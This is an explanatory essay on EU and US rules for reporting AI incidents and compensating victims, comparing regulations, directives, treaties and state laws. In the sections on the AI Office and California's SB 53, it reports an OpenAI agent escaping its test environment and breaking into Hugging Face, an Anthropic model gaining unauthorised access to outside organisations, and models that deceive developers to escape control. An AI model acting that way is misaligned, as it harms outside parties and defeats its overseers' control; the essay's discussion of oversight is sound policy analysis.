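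The company will want to correct the system at once, since people in Porto are still calling for ambulances. Under Article 73, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It should therefore keep a copy of the March version and its logs, tell the authorities, and then send out the correction.

The report goes to Portugal because the woman died there. If ambulance services in Belgium and Slovenia use the same program, they depend on what the Portuguese authority does next. That authority must notify the Commission immediately, but the draft's section on the Commission's task is only a short note about informing other authorities and an alert system. The draft barely explains how other countries will be warned, which was the best reason for a European reporting duty.

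The route changes if the company built the program on its own general-purpose model. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office alone supervises most such systems and receives the report. It must then pass the information to the authority in the state where the provider or its representative is situated, which in this case is Denmark. The amended article does not mention the state where the death occurred, here Portugal, although the AI Office could still contact the Portuguese authorities.

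If the company had built the program on another firm's model, and that model was among the most capable ones, the company might have to report the death to the Portuguese authority and the other firm might have to report it to the AI Office. If the program counted as a medical device, the company would report the death under the EU's rules on medical devices, and would report only a breach of fundamental rights to an authority under the AI Act.

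### No national text, and one date for everyone

The Portuguese parliament has no part in these steps. It does not have to enact Article 73, and it could not soften the wording the way Finland and Sweden have in their product liability drafts. In *Variola* (1973), the Court of Justice held that states may not reissue a regulation as national law in a way that hides its European origin.

A regulation does not need to be transposed, so the Commission has no national measures to check against the text, and a patient does not need consistent interpretation or a claim against the state to make up for a missing law. Irish hospitals are still waiting for a NIS2 law, but an Irish provider of a high-risk system will have to report incidents under the AI Act from the same day as a Danish one, whatever the Irish parliament does.

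A regulation is also much quicker to change. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, the Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Member states did not have to do anything further. When the EU postponed its rules on companies' sustainability reports in April 2025, those rules were in directives, so each state had to amend its own law by the end of the year.

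The speed has a disadvantage for states that were ready. In June 2026 only nine of the 27 had fully designated the authorities that the AI Act requires, according to the trade site Forkast. The European Union cited the slow creation of these authorities and missing technical standards among its reasons for the postponement. Because the Act is a regulation, people in the nine countries that were ready have to wait too. Under a directive that sets only a minimum, those nine could have started on the original date, and the others would have had a working example to copy.

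### What states may not add

Suppose that after the death in Porto, Portuguese politicians want providers to report deaths within three days and to report near misses as well.

A member state could not impose a three-day limit for reporting incidents, because Article 73 of the AI Act sets the deadline and a regulation does not allow a separate national one. The Act's first recital also rules out national restrictions on developing, marketing or using AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them.

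Near misses are a harder case. The Act doesn't mention them, and the Commission notes in its draft that the Act contains no duty to report mere incidents. A provider that challenged a national rule requiring such reports would probably win, although the omission could be read as leaving room for national law. The lawmakers chose a reporting threshold, and if Portugal required many more reports from providers of the same systems, it would be changing that threshold for everyone who sells there.

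Portugal could get the same information with less legal risk by requiring its ambulance services to record every dispatch error, whether a program or a person made it, and send the records to the health ministry. This would be a health care rule that covers AI only incidentally. It is less clear whether member states may add their own rules for ordinary chatbots and other systems outside the high-risk category. The Act regulates these systems lightly, and lawyers can argue either that the lawmakers left the rest to the states or that they wanted no further rules. The Court of Justice has not yet decided the question.

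The Act allows national rules on some points. States may adopt stricter laws on identifying people remotely by their faces or other features, and laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. The 2026 amendments added Article 60a, which lets each state decide whether to allow real-world tests of AI in vehicles and other products covered by separate EU safety laws.

The 2024 product liability directive also forbids stricter national rules, so such a ban does not by itself distinguish a regulation from a directive. The practical difference is how easily a breach is noticed. A state must write a law to transpose a directive, so someone has to compare that law with the directive to find a breach. If a state legislates on a point the AI Act has settled, the law's existence is enough to draw attention.

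### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office faced its first serious test in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Officials said both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to a report carried by Euronext.

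Commentators disagree on whether the EU AI Act required the Hugging Face incident to be reported. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubted that the Act required OpenAI's report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considered the incident reportable but warned that future incidents may not be.

The Act's wording leaves lawyers room to disagree about whether it required a report. Breaking into a company's servers is not on the Act's list of harms, unless it seriously harms property or exposes people's data in breach of their rights. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a general-purpose model's life as beginning with its main training run. The Code of Practice, which both companies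 signed, lists cyberattacks among the breaches to report within five days. OpenAI may therefore have had to report under the voluntary code, even though the law did not clearly require it.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and used them that month to request information from more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

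Separate requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, reports that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

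Central reporting worked well at the first step. The companies had one authority to call and called it early. Under the NIS2 rule on main establishments, a company with its European headquarters in Dublin would have answered to authorities in Ireland, which still has no NIS2 law. The AI Office could also question 30 companies at once, including Chinese ones, which no single national authority had a clear mandate to do.

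The later steps went less well. Months after the incidents, the Commission still had to ask how many there had been, basic information that a report should contain. Until someone checks it, a report contains only what the company chooses to include. Checking needs staff, and according to Fortune (2026) the AI Office was to get 38 more people to monitor companies, a small number for an industry whose largest firms employ thousands.

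The Commission does have strong powers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission had announced no such measure by early December. The lawyers' dispute matters here too, because a company facing a recall would surely argue that the Act did not cover its tests.

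The form of the law does not explain why these reports went to one place, since Article 73 of the same regulation sends its reports to national authorities. Centralising was a separate decision, but a directive could hardly have carried it out, because a directive cannot by itself oblige a company to report to an office in Brussels.

### The parts that still depend on governments

The case for treating the AI Act as very different from a directive is strongest for the duties of companies and weaker for everything that makes those duties work. The seven points on which national rules for reporting cyberattacks can differ are a fair way to measure how different the Act is.

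| Point | What the AI Act settles for high-risk systems | What states still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers, or deployers who cannot reach the provider | Nothing |
| Trigger | The four kinds of harm | Nothing in law, though authorities may read "serious" differently |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | Nothing |
| Recipient | The market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Which body that is, and how many there are |
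| Form | A draft common template | Languages and portals, and whether to insist on the template |
| Penalty | No amount for a missing report | The amount |
| Later use | General duties of confidentiality | Rules of evidence and access to documents |

Article 99 of the Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of certain duties. These don't include a provider's duty to report a serious incident, but they do include having a reporting procedure, which is part of the provider's quality management, so an authority may be able to punish a missing report indirectly. Otherwise each member state sets its own penalty for failing to report, which must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

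NIS2, a directive, sets a minimum level for each state's maximum fine for failing to report an incident. The AI Act, a regulation, sets no such minimum, so on this point the directive aligns national law more. The 2026 amendments fixed this only for systems under the AI Office, which may now fine breaches of any applicable provision at the €15 million or 3% level.

States are also late in naming their authorities, much as they are in transposing directives. The deadline was August 2025, and most had not fully met it ten months later. The Commission has a weaker remedy here than it has against late transposition, because it cannot ask for a fine the first time it sues. To seek a fine against a state without a working AI authority, it would have to win one case and then bring another.

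German lawyers call a regulation that needs national legislation to work a *hinkende Verordnung*, or limping regulation. The Court of Justice accepts such regulations. In *Monte Arcosu* (2001), a farming company in Sardinia relied on EU regulations that left states to define which companies counted as full-time farmers. Italy had not done so for companies like this one. The Court held that the company could not claim the status directly from the regulations, because they gave the state a choice that it had not yet made. A missing national rule can leave someone without a right under a regulation, as it can under a directive.

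The GDPR is the best-known example of a regulation that leaves discretion to member states. In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (2022), the Court noted that the regulation's "opening clauses" let states adopt additional, stricter or derogating rules, and that the GDPR does not fully harmonise the field in that respect. The AI Act has fewer such clauses, but its drafters have recently moved towards more national discretion and less prescription. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a uniform template for providers' monitoring plans and provided for a voluntary template instead.

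"Partly a directive" describes the enforcement of the AI Act quite well, but not its obligations. If Portugal never names an authority, the Danish company still has a duty to report under Article 73, and the Commission can still hear about the death. Under a directive that Portugal never transposed, the company would have no such duty.

### From a breach of the Act to damages

The AI Act gives victims little basis for a civil claim. They can complain to an authority, and people affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer for an explanation. The Act has no equivalent of Article 82 of the GDPR, which grants compensation for breaches, because the Commission intended to deal with civil claims in the proposed directive it later withdrew. National courts therefore decide how a breach affects a civil claim.

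In Germany the main route to compensation is section 823(2) of the Civil Code. Anyone who culpably breaks a law intended to protect another person, known as a protective law, must compensate that person, even for purely financial loss. The claimant must show that the law protects individuals as well as the public, that she is one of the people it protects, and that her harm is of the kind it was meant to prevent.

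Some of the Act's provisions fit this test better than others. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic nude images of identifiable people without their consent, if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The European Union justified the ban by citing the harm to victims' dignity and private life, and stated that the ban does not affect national remedies. A woman in Hamburg whose colleague uses such a system to make images of her has a strong argument that the ban is a protective law. If a court agreed, she could sue the provider as well as the colleague.

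The duty to train high-risk systems on suitable data is also a plausible candidate. A self-employed translator who loses income because a biased system refused her a loan could argue that the duty exists to prevent exactly that. The bakery with the wrong credit score could not make this argument, because the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk only when it concerns natural persons. The data rules do not apply until December 2027, so the translator has no breach to rely on before then.

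The reporting duty is the most doubtful. Suppose the Danish company conceals the death in Porto, and in April the same fault delays an ambulance in Dresden and a man dies. His family could argue that reporting exists to protect the next caller, and the company would answer that it exists to inform authorities. The draft guidance mentions early warning and corrective measures, which supports the family's argument, but also accountability and public trust, which supports the company's.

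If the court sides with the family, it must still decide whether a report would have prevented the death. The company had to report by 17 March, and the authority then had seven days, until 24 March, to act. That leaves time before April, but the Portuguese authority might only have asked for more information. Establishing fault would be easier in Lyon, because French law treats the breach of a statutory duty as a fault without asking whom the statute was meant to protect. A French judge could also compensate the family for the lost chance that a warning would have prevented the death.

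Both families would do better to start with a product liability claim, which doesn't require them to prove fault. The argument over protective laws matters most to people the product liability directive doesn't cover, such as the translator.

The Court of Justice could narrow the national differences. In *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), a German buyer sued over software that reduced a diesel car's exhaust cleaning at certain temperatures. German courts had refused to treat the EU's approval rules for cars as laws protecting individual buyers. The Court of Justice held that they were, and that states must give those buyers a right to compensation. Three months later the German Federal Court of Justice accepted claims under section 823(2), generally for 5 to 15% of the purchase price.

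The Court does not always go that far. In *Schmitt* (2017), a woman with defective breast implants sued the body that had inspected the manufacturer's quality system. The Court agreed that the EU's rules on medical devices aimed to protect patients, but left the inspector's liability to national law. The Court could rule either way on the AI Act, and no case over the high-risk duties can arise until someone breaks them after December 2027.

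### The report as evidence

A provider's incident report could also be useful evidence for a claimant. Article 73 requires a report once a causal link is reasonably likely, and a claimant must show a likely link to benefit from the product liability directive's presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove. A company that tells an authority its program probably contributed to a death has therefore gone a long way towards showing this for the family. The company can reply that it reported out of caution before it knew the facts, which may well be true if its first report was incomplete.

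The woman's family in Porto could ask the court to order the company to disclose its copy of the incident report. The judge would have to protect trade secrets, but nothing in the directive exempts such reports. Whether the family could get the authority's copy depends on national law. Sweden's constitution makes documents held by public bodies open unless a statute protects them, while other countries give companies' confidential information much wider protection. The AI Office may use information from its investigations only for the purposes of the AI Act. It opens its files to the companies it investigates, but the amendments give victims no similar access.

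Under NIS2, notifying an incident does not in itself increase liability. Article 73 of the AI Act contains no such rule. A careful lawyer will therefore advise a provider to report the facts, leave out opinions about the cause, and take its time before deciding that a causal link between its system and the incident is "likely". That delay is bad for everyone who uses the system in the meantime.

Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer. A 2014 EU regulation on reporting occurrences in civil aviation forbids authorities and airlines to use the reports to attribute blame or liability. Victims can still prove the same facts from other evidence, but their lawyers may have to reconstruct at great expense what an airline has already written down. The Commission could not introduce such protection for AI providers in its final guidance, because guidance cannot require a national court to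 disregard evidence. The Parliament and the Council would have to amend the AI Act.

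## Using the method outside the European Union

Four institutions give an EU directive its force:

1. A legislature that can bind a state by majority vote.
2. A body that takes late or disobedient states to court. In the EU this is the Commission.
3. A court whose interpretation of the common rules prevails over national law.
4. Remedies for individuals, such as compensation from a state that failed to transpose a directive.

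Without these institutions, a directive has little more force than a recommendation. Few groups of states have all four, and the arrangements that come closest are extensions of the EU.

### Non-members that apply EU directives

The European Economic Area (EEA) extends the EU's internal market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which have no vote on EU laws. After the EU adopts a directive on the internal market, a joint committee decides by consensus whether to add it to the EEA Agreement. The three states have to transpose the directive only if it is added. The 1985 product liability directive is in the agreement, so someone injured by a defective product in Oslo has had much the same strict liability claim as someone in Stockholm.

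Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway can refuse a directive under the European Economic Area agreement, but the EU may then suspend the related part of the agreement. Norway's government announced in 2011 that it would refuse a directive on postal services, and the next government dropped the refusal in 2013.

Delay is the more common problem. The 2016 directive on network security entered the EEA Agreement only in 2023, after the EU had replaced it with NIS2. Norway's law implementing the 2016 directive took effect in October 2025, about seven years after EU states had to apply the same rules on reporting cyberattacks.

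Under the European Economic Area (EEA) Agreement, the EFTA Surveillance Authority can sue Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway before the EFTA Court. Both bodies are separate from the EU's institutions. The court can rule that a state has broken the agreement but cannot fine it, and its answers to questions from national judges are advisory. The agreement also does not require national courts to directly apply a directive that the state has not written into national law, even in a case against the state.

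The right to compensation from a state that transposes a directive incorrectly did carry over to Iceland under the EEA Agreement. When Erla María Sveinbjörnsdóttir lost her job because her employer went bankrupt, Iceland's wage guarantee scheme refused to pay her because her brother owned 40% of the company. The directive on insolvent employers, which Francovich had also relied on in Italy, did not allow that exclusion. In 1998 the EFTA Court advised that a state must pay for loss caused by incorrect transposition, though the EEA Agreement contains no such rule, and the Icelandic courts awarded her damages.

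Northern Ireland left the EU with the rest of the United Kingdom, but the Windsor Framework, the agreement between the UK and the EU on Northern Ireland's trade, keeps a list of EU laws on goods in force there. The list includes the 1985 product liability directive and also covers any law that replaces a listed one, so the UK should put the directive's 2024 replacement into Northern Irish law by 9 December 2026. For the listed laws, the Commission can sue the UK, courts in Belfast can refer questions to the Court of Justice, and people have the same remedies as in a member state.

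If a dispatch program that goes on sale in January 2027 sends an ambulance to a heart patient in Belfast far too late, he should be able to get a disclosure order against the developer and rely on the new presumptions. A patient in Liverpool would have only the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which transposed the old directive.

Northern Ireland has lost its say in making EU law. Its people no longer elect members of the European Parliament, and no British minister sits in the Council. Since 2023, 30 of the 90 members of its Assembly, from at least two parties, have been able to ask the UK government to block a new version of a listed law. The UK and the EU must both agree before an entirely new EU law is added to the list.

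Norway accepts laws it did not vote on because it wants access to a very large market, and Northern Ireland's arrangement avoids a customs border with Ireland. Other countries that want to align their AI rules would need a comparable reason to accept laws they had no part in making.

### West Africa's own directives

The West African Economic and Monetary Union (UEMOA, from its French initials) has eight members, including Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire and Mali. Its treaty borrows heavily from the EU's and, on paper, contains nearly all the same legal machinery. Ministers can adopt directives by a two-thirds majority, and these bind states as to the result. The union's acts prevail over national law, a commission can sue states, and national judges can refer questions to a court in Ouagadougou.

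The West African Economic and Monetary Union issued directives on public finance in 2009. Member states had to transpose them by the end of 2011 and switch to budgets organised by programme from 2017. Burkina Faso switched in 2017, but Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire did so only in 2020. The International Monetary Fund had also pressed for these reforms in its lending, so this progress was partly due to outside pressure.

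The UEMOA commission has rarely, if ever, sued a state for implementing a directive late. Since 2013 it has instead held a yearly review with each government and scored the country on how many reforms it has carried out. A low score may embarrass a finance minister, but the state faces no penalty.

ECOWAS, a larger West African organisation, adopted a directive on cybercrime in 2011 and gave its member states until the start of 2014 to legislate. Nigeria passed its law in 2015 and Sierra Leone in 2021. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left the organisation in January 2025.

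A finished directive is still very useful to a justice ministry with only two or three people to draft technology laws, whether or not anyone enforces it. But countries adopt the text at different times, so a company selling in eight countries cannot count on all of them having the same rules.

A regional court can receive many cases even without a strong prosecutor. The court of the Andean Community, whose members are Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, has answered thousands of questions from national authorities, nearly all about patents and trademarks. National trademark offices apply Andean law every day, and companies that lose there go to court. A regional rule on AI incidents would similarly need a national office that applies it routinely and parties who gain by contesting its decisions, but few companies would go to court in order to report more incidents.

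### Treaties

States outside any such union can sign a treaty, which binds only those that ratify it. The main AI treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026.

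The convention takes effect three to four months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU is not a member state, so three of the four missing ratifications have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine. If all four arrived tomorrow, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

The convention would do little to align national rules on liability and incident reporting. It requires parties to provide effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights, and to assess and manage risks, but it does not settle who pays for an injury or require anyone to report an incident to an authority.

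The convention also leaves more to governments than a directive would. Each party declares how it will deal with private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles to them, Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely mainly on the AI Act. The parties are to report to a conference of all parties and settle disputes by negotiation. No prosecutor or court enforces their obligations, so the convention keeps only the directive method's shared aim and freedom to choose the means.

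Product liability offers a fairly direct comparison between a treaty and a directive, because Europe tried both at about the same time. In 1977 the Council of Europe opened a convention on product liability for injury and death. Austria, Belgium, France and Luxembourg signed it, but no country ratified it, so it never took effect. The Commission proposed a directive in 1976, which became law in 1985 and still governs claims today. The comparison is slightly biased against the treaty, since governments had less reason to ratify it while they were negotiating the directive.

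States can agree on treaties quickly after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it took effect in October. It requires governments to warn one another when radiation may cross a border. Separate treaties cover compensation, and several countries with many reactors, including China, have not joined any of them. A government gives up little by promising warnings, and it hopes to receive them in return, but promising to pay foreign victims costs it much more.

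The World Health Organization comes closer to a legislature. Its assembly can adopt health regulations by majority, and these bind every member that does not opt out in time. States must notify the organisation within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency, but nobody can sue a government that stays silent to protect its exports or tourism.

Some European politicians want an arrangement of this kind for AI. In the October debate in Strasbourg that Soares covered, Axel Voss proposed an inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing, incident notification and liability requirements. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, the EU hopes the Democrats' victory in the November midterms will make a global pact easier. The nuclear record suggests that negotiators should separate notification from liability,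 because an agreement on notification could succeed without one on liability.

### A common form for AI incidents

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cannot legislate, but it can publish standards. Its 2025 paper *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* is meant to let countries report incidents in a common way while each responds according to its own policies. A directive also combines shared requirements with national choices, but no state has to adopt the OECD framework.

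The framework is essentially a form with 29 criteria, which cover such things as what happened, the harm, the people affected, the industry, and the data and model behind the system. Seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident. The OECD chose the criteria from an initial list of 88 based on their relevance, their frequency and comments from officials and experts. It drew that list from its own scheme for classifying AI systems, a database of AI incidents, a portal on product recalls and its monitor of news about AI incidents.

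The OECD reporting framework marks some items as mandatory, meaning that a report is incomplete without them. It doesn't require anyone to file a report, and it sets no deadline, recipient or penalty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, lists seven choices in designing such a system. They include who submits and receives reports, whether reporters stay anonymous, how to enforce the duty to report and what happens after a report is filed. The OECD framework helps with another of these choices, the type of incident to report, but leaves most of the rest open.

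Still, NIS2 failed to align reporting forms, and governments that would disagree over fines have little reason to disagree over the order of fields on a form. If a dispatch program from one company failed in Porto, Tokyo and Toronto, three reports with the same fields would let an analyst spot the common fault. This would be much harder if authorities filled in only the seven mandatory fields and recorded nothing about the model, which is a good reason to make more of the 29 fields mandatory.

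Binding law can also include questions from a voluntary reporting form. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents seeks to match the OECD framework wherever possible. A provider in Denmark would then have to answer some OECD questions because EU law requires the report, while a Canadian company would answer them only if its own government or customers asked.

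### American states that copy one another

The United States has a strong legislature, prosecutor and supreme court, but so far the states have written its rules on reporting AI incidents. California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and a third law, which Illinois passed in the summer of 2026, both take effect on 1 January 2027.

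| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force on 6 December 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

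Counsel Stack reproduces California's reporting section, IRMI gives the New York terms, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives those for Illinois. The 24-hour warnings go to the police or safety authority appropriate to the danger.

The laws cover only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. They would not normally cover an ambulance service's dispatch program, even if it harmed many people.

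If a developer learns enough on Tuesday 12 January 2027 to believe that a reportable incident has happened, it must report to New York and Illinois by that Friday and to California by 27 January. The company is unlikely to write a separate report for California, so in practice the shortest deadline becomes the national one. A directive would aim for the same result, but here it comes about because companies sell their models in every state.

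New York's law originally differed much more from California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the changes. Lawmakers adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. New York's original threshold for deaths or serious injuries was 100 people. Lawmakers also dropped the yearly outside audit and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first offence and from $30 million to $3 million for repeat offences. California's maximum is $1 million for both.

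IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this the "Sacramento Effect", and the GW Regulatory Studies Center says the three laws appear to be deliberately coordinated. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. New York aligned its law in about three months, far less time than the Commission takes to get an EU state to correct a faulty transposition.

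Aligned laws can diverge just as easily. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's regulator can write rules on how the law works, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature. Illinois will require the outside audits that New York dropped, starting on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

In the summer of 2026, California gained a reason to act before other states again. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. Much of the law's definition of a critical safety incident depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in caused none of these. The definition also covers models that deceive their developers to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially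 higher catastrophic risk. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, made this request in August. If California widens its definition, New York and Illinois will have to decide for themselves whether to follow.

These laws give victims little direct help. New York's act creates no right for individuals to sue over a breach, though it does not affect their existing claims. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a victim's lawyer would have to seek the developer's copy through the court.

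### Uniform laws, and why Congress cannot issue a directive

American states also have an organised way to adopt similar laws. The Uniform Law Commission, whose members the states appoint, has drafted uniform acts for them since 1892. Unlike a directive, a uniform act does not bind the states. Each legislature decides whether to enact it, may change its wording, and has no deadline. One of these acts, the Uniform Commercial Code, is law in almost every state in nearly the same form, largely because banks and traders wanted it.

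Liability rules have spread with even less organisation. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, published a short rule holding sellers strictly liable for dangerously defective products. Courts and legislatures in nearly all US states adopted some version of it over the next two decades, though the versions define defects differently and allow different defences.

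When states copy each other's laws without a common text, the process can take a long time and leave many differences. California's law requiring notice to people whose personal data was stolen took effect in 2003. In 2018, Alabama became the last state to pass such a law, and the 50 laws still differ on what triggers a notice and when it is due. Florida sets a 30-day limit, while many states have required only notice without unreasonable delay.

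The US Congress cannot order all 50 states to enact a reporting law by a certain date, as an EU directive can require of member states. In *New York v. United States* (1992), a case about radioactive waste, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order a state legislature to pass a law. The central feature of a directive is therefore unconstitutional in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

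Congress has two lawful substitutes for a directive. It can attach conditions to federal funding. A 1984 law withheld part of the federal highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 1988 every state had complied. Congress can also regulate companies itself but let states take over if their rules meet a federal standard. California and about 20 other states run their own workplace safety programmes on this basis, and the programmes must be at least as effective as the federal one.

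The second model would suit incident reporting well. California's law already provides for the reverse, allowing its Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that then breaks the federal rule also breaks state law. New York's act has the same mechanism but requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report.

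### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

If Congress creates its own reporting duty, it has to decide what happens to the state laws. It can set a floor and let states keep or adopt stricter rules, as under minimum harmonisation, or it can pre-empt state law completely so that only the federal rule applies, as under maximum harmonisation. A federal statute binds companies directly, without states having to transpose it, so it resembles an EU regulation in form.

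Two US Supreme Court cases show how much it matters whether federal rules set a minimum or a uniform standard. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug's label, but in 2009 the Court let her keep the damages she had won for its inadequate warning, because FDA approval set only a minimum standard. Charles Riegel was injured when a balloon catheter burst during heart treatment. The FDA had approved the catheter, and in 2008 the Court held that his claims under New York law were barred because the federal law on medical devices forbids states to impose requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones.

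Riegel lost more than Danish shoppers did after 2006, when they could no longer hold retailers strictly liable but could still claim from the producer. When the EU sets a ceiling on national rules, it usually provides a common rule to replace them, whereas Congress can remove state rules without giving victims another remedy.

A floor is harder to apply when neither of two laws is stricter on every point. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, whereas the state laws mostly do, but that it omitted models that deceive their developers. The draft was therefore stricter than the state laws on near misses and looser on deception. Somebody would have to decide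 point by point which law should prevail, as with national additions to NIS2.

The draft proposed a temporary ceiling that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the wording could cover all three laws on the largest models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping pre-emption made it harmful on balance.

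An expiry date is a sensible idea because a bad ceiling then lasts only until the date in the statute. EU lawmakers, who were slow to drop the €500 threshold for product liability claims, could copy the idea. The drawback is that three years is a long time in AI, and the states would lose the chance to learn from one another when everyone knows least.

### The bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law on AI incident reporting yet. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one that would require developers to report incidents and undergo outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

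By 4 December there were three more ambitious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
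- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

Hashim and colleagues call the absence of pre-emption a remarkable shift. Trahan had co-written the June draft, which would have stopped states from setting stricter rules for three years, but her own bill six months later set only minimum standards.

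The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would matter most to a victim like Hugging Face. Of the rules in these countries, it comes closest to what members of the European Parliament want to restore, and it would apply in all 50 states without action by their legislatures. But most of the act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

None of the three bills is likely to pass in its current form. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but to enact a bill they will still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber.
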